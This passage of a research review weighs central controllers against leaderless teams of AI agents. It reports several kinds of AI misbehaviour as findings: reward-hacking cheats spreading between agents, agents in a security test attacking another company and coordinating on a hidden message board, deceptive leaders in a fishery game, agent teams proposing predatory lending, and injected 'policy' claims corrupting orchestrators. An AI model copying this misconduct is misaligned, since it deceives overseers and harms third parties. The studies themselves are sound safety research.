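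Every group contained the same five dispositions, ranging from slightly competitive (−15 degrees) to altruistic (60 degrees) on the psychological scale used in the fishery. The most selfish player gave about 3 blocks of time per round to repairs, and the most altruistic gave about 7.

Without a leader, 81% of these groups survived. Slumbers and colleagues then gave one player the title of leader but no formal powers. When everybody knew who the leader was, survival averaged 83% across the five dispositions. When only the leader knew, or when everybody except the leader knew, it averaged 67%. In all three versions, survival was lowest when the leader was one of the two most generous players.

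Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders succeeded through what they said to the other players. One leader told the others that the settlement's health came first, while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. The others may have worked harder as a result. Slumbers and colleagues also suggest that generous players already contributed close to their maximum, so they had little more to give as leaders. This could explain why a generous leader adds nothing, but not why groups with a secret or unaware generous leader survived less often than groups with no leader.

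Several differences between the experiments could explain why these results differ from the fishery's. In Port of Mars, the selfish player was in the group whether or not it led, so changing the leader did not change the group's members. In the fishery, replacing a prosocial leader with a competitive one also added a member that took 35 tons a month.

The players' rewards also differed. A selfish fisherman keeps whatever it catches before the lake collapses, so it can gain by emptying the lake before others do. But a selfish settler loses all its points if the settlement fails, so it has a strong reason to get the others to do the repairs. A selfish settler who leads is partly aligned by the definition used here, because it ranks collapse last, as the group does.

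The most selfish settler was also only just inside the competitive range, which went down to −45 degrees in the fishery. Its closest match in the fishery may be the individualistic leader, which did far less damage than the competitive one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and honest instructions, groups under an individualistic leader caught 222 tons, almost as much as groups under a prosocial one. They caught only 133 tons when deception was allowed.

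So a leader's generosity is a poor guide to how well its group will do. The outcome depends more on whether the leader would itself lose from the group's collapse, and whether it can take a large share first. The Port of Mars result is too weak to show that selfish leaders are better in general, because it comes from one small model in which the groups already survived most of the time.

### How far a leader's aim can drift

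Leaders in both experiments kept their initial disposition. Researchers use evolutionary models to study how dispositions change when leaders who take more for themselves do better.

*Can justice be fair when it is blind?* (Perret, Powers and colleagues, 2018) models 500 agents, with one leader and a clique of 24 close allies. The leader divides a fixed amount of resources. Despotism runs from 0, where everyone gets the same, to 1, where the leader gets about seven times as much as an ordinary follower. Agents with more resources pass their attitudes on to others, so leaders tend to become more despotic over time.

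The threat of revolt limits this. Each follower judges the leader by its own share and by the opinions of the agents it hears from. If more than a tenth of the population is dissatisfied enough to rebel, the leader and the clique lose their positions. But clique members do well under the leader, and many agents listen to them. Followers who have few links to one another therefore hear mostly from satisfied agents and underestimate how unfair the division is.

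When followers' tolerance for unfairness was fixed, despotism reached 0.71 in the most centralised network and 0.35 in the least, so a leader could take about four times a follower's share in the first and twice in the second. Strong links between followers largely cancelled the influence of the clique. When followers' tolerance could also evolve, leaders became more despotic overall and these links helped less, because rebels took a loss and needed enough others to join them.

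In this model, a controller can become worse for its subordinates without anyone giving it a bad aim, if it gains from taking more and its subordinates learn about its conduct mainly from those it favours. The model cannot show whether a group is better off with a leader, because the amount to divide is always the same and the leader therefore does not change W.

Perret and colleagues compare their result with two experiments on people. In both, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. Proposers kept 60% on average when the other player could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, and 72% when the other player had to accept.

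### What happens when a national leader dies

Real countries offer evidence on a much larger scale, but leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a new leader arrives may have nothing to do with the leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably came from the change of leader.

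Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4%. Many other deaths made no visible difference to growth.

Across all 57 deaths, growth changed by almost exactly zero on average. But the changes were unusually large in both directions, with a variance 31% higher than chance would produce. This gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Let θ be the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, that one standard deviation of leader quality makes. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, replacing one with another adds 2θ² to the variance of the change. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points from year to year, so chance alone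 gives a variance of 2 × 6²/5 when comparing two five-year averages. Then

2θ² = 0.31 × 2 × 6²/5,

and θ is about 1.5 points a year. Over ten years, a difference of that size makes an economy about 16% larger.

The effect was stronger in autocracies, at about 2.1 points, and Jones and Olken could not detect one in democracies. Among autocrats, it was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the leader. This is what one would expect from central control, since giving one person more power makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

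European monarchs provide a similar test over a longer period. Kings and queens inherited their positions regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had made some less able than others. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used these facts to study the effect of ability among 339 monarchs in 13 states. They estimate that one standard deviation more ability led to a 16% gain in territory and a 14% gain in urban population over a reign. Where parliaments limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

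Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. They too found that national leaders affect the economy, and that the effect is larger in autocracies. They also found clear evidence that sports coaches affect their teams' performance, but little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance.

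Even where leaders matter, people can rarely tell from the results which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much 650 national leaders who had held office for at least three years contributed to economic growth. The estimate was indistinguishable from zero for 93% of them. Assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each one by average growth during their time in office. The best estimate attributed to the leader only about a sixth of the difference between actual and expected growth, so if a country grew 3 percentage points faster than expected, about half a point would be attributed to its leader. Autocrats were no easier to judge, because growth in autocracies also varies more for reasons other than the leader.

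This is a reason to be cautious about testing a controller by watching its results. An AI controller may be easier to assess than a president, since its owner can run it many times in the same simulated situation. But this doesn't help if the controller behaves differently in the simulation, or if the situations that matter most are rare.

The comparison with AI controllers has other limits. National growth leaves out much of what people care about. The studies of modern leaders cannot separate bad aims from incompetence or bad advice, and the study of monarchs is mainly about ability. Countries choose their leaders separately, whereas thousands of groups might use copies of the same AI model, so a single bad aim could affect all of them. Because another leader takes over when a president or king dies, the deaths show how far apart good and bad leaders are, but not how well a country would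 have done with no leader, which is the third number needed for the break-even rule.

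## How do errors and misconduct spread with and without a centre?

A controller with the right aim can still spread harm. When every message in a team passes through a hub, the hub can catch a worker's mistake before anyone else relies on it. But if the hub makes a mistake or misses one, everyone receives it. Peers who talk directly have no such checkpoint, though each can compare what several others say. Kim and colleagues' amplification factors are estimates of extra work, not of how mistakes spread, so they can't be used to tell which effect is larger. Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on where a mistake starts and whether anyone corrects it.

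### A threshold for spreading

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim in a team of agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, an agent that reads the claim in a colleague's message adopts it with probability β, the transmission rate. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then

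next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent keeps a claim it already holds. The second is the chance that it does not yet hold the claim and picks it up from at least one colleague.

While few agents hold the claim, its spread grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, which measures how fast exposures multiply along its links. The claim therefore spreads at first if

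βρ > δ.

In a complete network of n agents, everyone reads everyone else, so each holder exposes n − 1 others per round and ρ = n − 1. In a star, the hub exposes n − 1 workers but each worker exposes only the hub, so exposures multiply by n − 1 every two rounds and ρ = √(n − 1). With five agents, ρ is 4 for the complete network and 2 for the star. With 101 agents, the values are 100 and 10. If the two rates were the same in both layouts, a claim would spread less easily in a star.

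The rates differed. Xie and colleagues planted a codeword in teams of five agents, tracked it for five rounds and fitted β and δ to the results.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

A chain with a few backward links had a β of 0.85 and a δ of 0.020, and the codeword reached 82% of its agents. The star's β is nearly twice the complete network's, which almost cancels the star's advantage in ρ. Its β may be higher because a worker in a star reads only the hub's message, while an agent in a complete network divides its attention among four messages.

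The threshold is not very informative for these teams, because the agents hardly ever dropped the codeword. In the complete network, β would have to fall below 0.6% to stop the early growth. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. But when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with false instructions, δ was still no higher than 0.02.

The chain shows another limit of the threshold. Its ρ is zero because no agent receives its own error back, so the error cannot keep multiplying. The error can still pass down the chain once, which in a short job is enough to reach almost every agent.

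### Where the mistake starts

Xie and colleagues also set up two software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, as stars and planted an error either at the hub or with a worker. When the error began at the hub, the infection rate was 100% in both frameworks. When it began with a worker, the hub usually stopped it, and the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

If an error is equally likely to begin with any of four agents, LangGraph's average infection rate is about 32%. If two thirds of errors begin at the hub, the average rises to about 70%. Both figures are below the 98% to 100% reached in networks where every agent reads everything. On this evidence, a hub reduces the spread of honest mistakes overall.

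The hub, or orchestrator, may well be the main source of failures. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses failed tasks in four kinds of agent team and attributes only 32.4% of them to the workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. This does not mean that orchestrators make more mistakes, since they can catch workers' mistakes but often have nobody above them to catch their own.

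How well the hub checks claims matters at least as much as its position. In nearly every test by Xie and colleagues, a bare false claim in a message corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of tasks. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted 77% to 100% of tasks in five of six frameworks. The exception was CrewAI, where it corrupted 32% to 52%. LangGraph has the same star structure as CrewAI, yet the figure there was at least 98%.

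A checker also has to block the errors it finds. Xie and colleagues added a program that compares each claim with verified ones before passing it on. In LangGraph, the program's strictest version cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of agents the error reached from 80% to 4%. By the formula, the error was still growing by about 7% a round, but the job ended before it spread far. When the program flagged errors without blocking them, only 3.1% of runs ended with a clean result, compared with 2.2% without a checker.

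### Teams with one faulty member

A widely quoted result favours hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six designs for language-model teams on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. They made one agent at a time faulty, either by rewriting its instructions to make it introduce subtle errors or by altering its messages.

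| Structure | Fall in performance | Faulty agent | Agent with the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | Debater or solver | Judge or critic |
| Peers | 10.5% | Assistant or programmer | User or assistant |
| One-way chain | 23.7% | Coder | Tester |

The agent at the top of the hierarchy was never the faulty one, so the result shows only that a sound controller protects a team against a faulty subordinate.

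Huang and colleagues made the task-giver faulty in two of the other designs, a pair of peers and a chain. On programming problems, the pair scored 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. The chain scored 22.0 and 26.8. The lower scores with a faulty task-giver fit the hub experiments, but the gaps amount to only seven or eight of 164 problems, so chance could explain much of them.

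The hierarchies also had several agents attempt the same job, so the judge could compare versions, while the chains had a single coder. These extra attempts may have protected the team more than the judge's rank did.

Teams can also check work without a controller. In one chain of agents tested by Huang and colleagues, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent that it could challenge the others' work raised the score to 70.7, recovering 83% of the loss. Also adding an inspector that corrected messages raised it to 75.0.

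### Malicious groups

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of harmful agents did more harm without a leader than with one, in simulations of both a social network and an online marketplace. In each simulation, 100 of 1,000 agents shared a harmful aim, and they either followed a leader or watched and imitated one another. One might expect the opposite result, because a leader can help a group coordinate, and good coordination makes a harmful group more dangerous.

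Ren and colleagues attribute this to variety. Agents without a leader behaved more diversely and explored the system more thoroughly, while agents under one leader came to behave alike. Benjamin and Abate's networked learners had a similar advantage over a central learner in the spreading-out tasks.

A better leader could order its followers to do different things, so by the copying argument a group with such a leader need not do worse than a leaderless one. The simulated leader was a small language model that broadcast tasks to the group, so the result is weak evidence about capable leaders. But it suggests that removing the leader of a harmful group may not be enough to stop the group.

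### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved teams

A team can also do harm when none of its members has a harmful aim. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal, and each of these tasks was based on conduct for which a US agency had taken action against a company. The other two tasks involved writing software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics, which for the proposals meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

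In one task reported by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the team scored higher than the single agent for business (0.8 versus 0.1) but lower for ethics (0.35 versus 1.0).

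Some of this gap arises because single agents refuse more often, and refusals receive a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals shrinks the average gap in ethics scores from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' messages. First, dividing the task hid the ethical question. An agent asked only for a financial projection did not consider who would be harmed, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, agents that raised objections often got no reply, and the others left those agents off later emails. A team can carry on this way without a member that refuses, while a single agent's refusal stops the project.

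Across 90 randomly chosen consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the layout made little difference to business or ethics scores. Centralised layouts (hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams) scored slightly lower on both.

The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and in one software task, but stayed the same in the other software task. With GPT-4.1, only some scenarios showed a gap, partly because the single agents already scored low on ethics.

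### When nobody is responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, examines why this happens and what helps. The basic team already has a controller, a project manager that divides the work among eight coders who cannot message one another.

In one task, the team writes a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions ask the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The test group has 28 patients with sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14 people, so the agents have to decide which goal to miss.

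With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result in one team task is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's result in another.

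Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in the news task. The 84% does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

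The next table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
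| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead is one of the coders, is responsible for making the whole program safe, and may change any coder's files. The safety document sets out the safety requirements, and the project manager writes it before dividing the work. The lead alone closed the sepsis gap but hardly helped with the news task, so the case for combining the lead with the document is stronger than the case for a lead alone.

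Several more obvious remedies were unreliable: having agents review one another's work, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety, and requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the project manager. The manager could judge only the concerns that reached it, and the coders often didn't look for any. Giving a controller formal responsibility is therefore not enough; some agent must test the whole result and have the authority to repair it.

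These scores leave out the cost of treating more patients. A program that treats every patient catches every case, so a higher safety score here means a more expensive program. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard because it saw the whole trade-off, though its choice was not necessarily the best one.

### Cheating between neighbours

Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna alone, 7% cheated.

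In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A more controlled test varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for Luna. Luna started at 44% largely because it was told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

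Vaid then built networks of 256 agents without a controller. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

That comparison probably overstates the neighbours' influence. On one problem, 11% of agents, or about 21 per network, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but at most six could have seen it. Most of the early cheating on that problem therefore started independently. No agents cheated on the other problem. Still, cheating on the first problem rose to 30% over the next three rounds, and the tests with planted records show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

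A central check can reduce or increase the spread of misconduct. The automatic test acted as a hub because its acceptance of the first cheat showed every reader of the record that the method worked and was allowed. When Vaid used an AI reviewer instead, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. The reviewer, like the program that flagged errors without blocking them, left the bad example where other agents could read it.

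Honest peers could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. With one cheater in a team and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the large networks, cheating was held to 12% with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

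*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar case outside such experiments, in which OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked another company, Hugging Face, and set up a hidden message board to coordinate. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have been partly an excuse.

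### Copies of one model

Agents can fail together without a controller or any exchange of messages. If they all run the same model, they share its knowledge gaps and habits, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity, in which agents influence one another.

Extra agents offer less protection when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of three checkers misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one error in a thousand. If they are identical copies that always miss the same errors, one error in ten still gets through, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

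*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much independence remains. If the errors of every pair of agents have correlation r, then n agents are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For agents running the same model, r was about 0.68, so ten of them were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies could never raise this above 1.5. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone at 70.2%.

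Mixing models makes agents' errors only partly independent. Across different models, r was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models that found about 60% agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links such overlap to shared components. Even models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

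Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as one another, but much worse at choosing different ones. This fits the earlier experiment in which agents crowded onto one server.

A shared model can lower welfare even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites a proof of this by Kleinberg and Raghavan. For example, if all employers screen applicants with the same program, every employer will reject a good applicant whom the program underrates. Separate, slightly less accurate judges might have given that person a second chance. The damage can also build up when agents act on a shared situation, such as a market price, because each error changes what all of them see next.

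Replacing one controller with a hundred independent copies of the same model removes the hub but leaves a common source of error. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The forecasting figures support this, since errors overlapped less across models. But the correlation was still 0.40, so a monitor from another family will miss many of the same mistakes.

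## Which limits on a controller keep the gains and reduce the danger?

A group can limit a controller to powers such as setting prices, making offers, giving advice or proposing rules, and leave the final choice to the agents. Such limits work best when each agent has an alternative that the controller cannot make worse, and when agents can see for themselves how well they are doing. They are much weaker when the controller also supplies the information the agents use to judge it. Researchers have rarely tested these limits against a hostile controller, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how each one works.

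### A toll on the narrow road

In Pigou's two-road example, all 1,000 drivers crowd onto the narrow road and take 1 minute each, while a planner would send 500 along each road. A toll can produce the same split without giving anyone an order. The standard method charges each driver for the delay she causes others. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, that delay comes to half a minute in total, so the toll should be worth half a minute of a driver's time. Drivers then choose the narrow road as long as

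x/1000 + 0.5 < 1,

which stops being true when x reaches 500.

The toll alone does not make the drivers better off. Those on the wide road still take 1 minute, and those on the narrow road take half a minute and pay a toll worth another half. The saving of 250 minutes all goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector shares the money equally, each driver gets back the value of a quarter of a minute.

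A selfish toll collector does little damage here. With a toll of t minutes, 1,000(1 − t) drivers use the narrow road, so revenue is highest at t = 0.5, which is also the best toll for traffic. The free wide road protects drivers even from a hostile collector who sets the toll so high that nobody uses the narrow road, because everyone would then take 1 minute, as they did without a toll. If the controller could charge for both roads, people who have to travel would lose that protection.

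The controller also needs to know how much drivers care about money. If they care half as much as it assumes, 750 of them use the narrow road and the total delay is 812.5 minutes. If they care twice as much, none of them use it and the total is 1,000 minutes again. Neither mistake makes traffic worse than having no toll, but this depends on the simple layout. In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, Brown and Marden (2019) prove that toll rules using only local information can be safe on parallel roads, even when drivers differ in how they respond. For sufficiently complex networks and varied drivers, any such rule that helps on one network must do harm on another.

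Experience with real tolls is only partly relevant. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites reviews which find that the benefits of road pricing exceed the costs, but mainly because people drive less rather than because they choose better routes. Tolls also affect rich drivers less than poor ones.

Drivers don't have to trust the controller much. They can see the price, time their own trips and take the free road.

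### Payments and contracts

A controller can also pay agents to do what it wants. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives an example in which a leader earns 5 if one of two robots changes its destination and 6 if both do. The first robot will change for a payment of 1 and the second for 2. The leader does best by paying only the first, which leaves it with 4, compared with 3 if it pays both. But a leader that starts by paying both and adjusts the payments in small steps will keep paying both, because if it cuts either payment slightly, that robot returns to its original destination. In a larger simulation, the leader's final result was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on where its search began.

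A leader that can only add payments to a robot's reward cannot make any robot worse off, provided the robots do not affect one another, as in this model. A misaligned leader then has to pay for what it wants. In the two-car example, the cafés could direct both cars to the beach road through a routing company. If they could only offer payments, they would need to give each car at least 6, because a car that switched to the motorway alone would earn 6 there. Each car would then get at least twice the 3 it gets without a controller.

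But a payment compensates only the agent that receives it. A buyer who offers every boat a little more per fish could empty a lake, because no boat's payment compensates the others for the fish they lose.

Agents can also agree on payments without a controller to set the terms. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, each agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

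*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts in four games with six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents proposed contracts, voted for one, and played under it if they accepted it. The table shows the average payoff under each arrangement, on a scale where 0% is what agents get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

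| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 7% |
| Agents see a new partner's record | 32% |
| Agents also see the records of that partner's past partners | 23% |
| Same partners meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Agents may delegate to a mediator | 70% |
| Agents may sign contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational agents can sustain full cooperation with contracts, mediators, repeated play or the longer records. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so none of these arrangements guarantees a good result. In simulations where users switched to better-scoring models, average payoffs with contracts, mediators and repeated play rose to at least 99%. Contracts need an enforcer, but one that only carries out published terms has much less power than a controller that writes them.

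### Mediators that agents can decline

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, and the other agents act for themselves. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose one that works as follows:

1. Every agent submits the action it would take and says whether it delegates.
2. The mediator works out what each agent would get if everyone took the submitted actions.
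3. It looks for new actions for the delegating agents that leave none of them worse off than that.
4. Among these, it picks the combination with the highest total payoff for the delegating agents.

In the two-agent game above, if both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator can make both cooperate, which raises each payoff from 1 to 2.

The rule that nobody may lose can block a coordination gain. If both self-driving cars submit "motorway" and delegate, the mediator leaves them both on the motorway, because a car sent along the beach road would get 2 instead of 3. The mediator could help only if the car that gained compensated the other, or if a coin toss could decide which car took the motorway, which would give each car 4 on average.

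Agents may also prefer to let others delegate. If all of Pigou's drivers delegate, the mediator sends half along each road, but a driver who declines can take the narrow road and be sure of the shorter trip. A driver has this advantage however many others delegate, so self-interested drivers would all decline and the gain would disappear. McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating never hurts with two agents, but note that declining can be better in larger groups.

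An older type of mediator deals with this by punishing agents that decline to delegate. When agents pick restaurants, for example, it sends every delegating agent to a restaurant that a non-delegating agent chose, so hardly anyone gets a table. In one simulation, two agents had to keep a river clean so that apples would grow. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because most attempts ended with both doing badly, but they learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time.

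The restaurant simulation also shows why the right to decline is useful. When the mediator had information about the agents' tastes, the total payoff was almost as high as under a central planner. When those tastes were mostly private, the planner often sent agents to places they did not want. The Pareto mediator, which was mistaken but not hostile, did much better than the planner because agents could decline.

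A mediator calculates what agents would have received without it, and a hostile one could exploit this because an agent sees its own payoff but cannot easily check the comparison. An agent that can still leave could decline mediation for a while and see whether it does better. In the river simulation, agents delegated for a whole episode at a time, so a hostile mediator would have had that long to do damage. The mediator also has no obligation to agents outside its group and may make them worse off.

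### Recommendations

Limiting a controller to advice seems to leave agents with more freedom than any other arrangement, since they can ignore it. But if they follow advice only when it serves them, it may achieve nothing. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that recommendations cannot change the outcome when there are many fully rational drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic.

They therefore studied agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent scores every route under each signal it might receive, and usually takes the highest-scoring route for the current signal. A recommender can predict which route each agent will take after each signal, and send the signal that leads to the intended route. In a road network where a new shortcut makes everyone slower, this method steered the agents to the best joint plan, even in large groups. Adding more possible signals increased the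 recommender's power.

The agents keep the right to choose, but it loses much of its value because the recommender controls the information they base their choices on. The method works whether or not the recommender's aim is good. The road network would be a poor place to test a misaligned recommender, because the drivers' own equilibrium is already the worst possible outcome. In a network that works well without advice, the same method could presumably make things worse. Agents would need information from elsewhere, such as their own records of travel times, to notice the harm.

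### Supervisors with small groups

Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, looks for the smallest amount of supervision that solves most of a coordination problem. In one simulation, 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid had to agree on one action from a set of equally good ones. Without supervision, different neighbourhoods tended to settle on different actions. Yu divided the grid into square districts, each with a supervisor that collected its members' actions and rewards. The supervisor picked the district's most popular action, or sometimes copied another supervisor's choice, and told its members the result. Members still chose for themselves, but learned faster if their action differed from the supervisor's.

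Larger districts produced more agreement but required more communication, which Yu measured by the distance between agents and their supervisor. Most of the improvement came as districts grew from about 2-by-2 to 8-by-8. With equal weight on disagreement and communication, 7-by-7 districts were best. The best size would change with different weights, but the pattern also appeared in a second problem, where 900 people decide each night whether to visit a bar with room for 540.

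A misaligned supervisor in a 7-by-7 district directly influences only 49 of the 900 agents. But supervisors also copy one another, with a probability that depends on the average reward each one reports. In Yu's formula, supervisors reporting equal rewards copy each other half the time, while one that reports 50 points more than another is copied 99% of the time. So a supervisor that exaggerated its results could spread a bad choice well beyond its own district, though Yu did not test this. Supervisors could prevent this spread by comparing rewards that the agents report directly.

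### Leaving, punishing and voting out

If agents can dismiss a controller, even a fairly risky one may be worth trying, as in the earlier calculation with the two cars. But the passengers in that example could cancel the service only because they noticed the detour.

The right to leave helps less when the controller can still affect those who leave. For example, a fisher who leaves a badly managed fishing group still depends on the lake the group fishes.

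An agent that punishes another usually bears a loss itself, so each agent would rather let others do it. Agents must also distinguish justified punishment from ordinary selfishness. Longer records were supposed to help them do this, but the models cooperated less when Tewolde and colleagues supplied them.

Elections avoid some of these problems because voting takes little effort and the result binds everyone. But voters need to know what the leader has done, and in the elected-leader fishery they depended on the leader's own reports. An election is therefore a much stronger limit if voters can check the fish stock themselves.

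### Rules the group writes itself

A group can also make binding rules without appointing a leader. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested this with five language-model agents that shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each catch, agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. A program tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery before the agents voted. Any law that won a majority then applied automatically in every round.

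Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. The main measure was intact survival, meaning the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Groups that expelled members could still count as intact. Each figure in the table comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

| Conditions | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
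| Abundance: the lake can supply 50 units a round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Decline: supply falls to 32.5, just below the 35 needed | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity: supply falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, writing laws raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points. The evidence is moderate because the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). Under fatal scarcity, 28 units could feed four agents but not five, so the group had to expel someone or live off savings. Agents often proposed expelling members, but across all three conditions only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named a victim passed.

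Rehm then changed the rules under fatal scarcity. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised intact survival to 15%, though the increase could be due to chance. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%, as did a shared reserve of 100 units. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, while ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five. So the group's resources and the quality of its reasoning mattered at least as much as who decided. The single ruler had no instructions to harm the others, so the experiment doesn't show how a misaligned ruler would behave.

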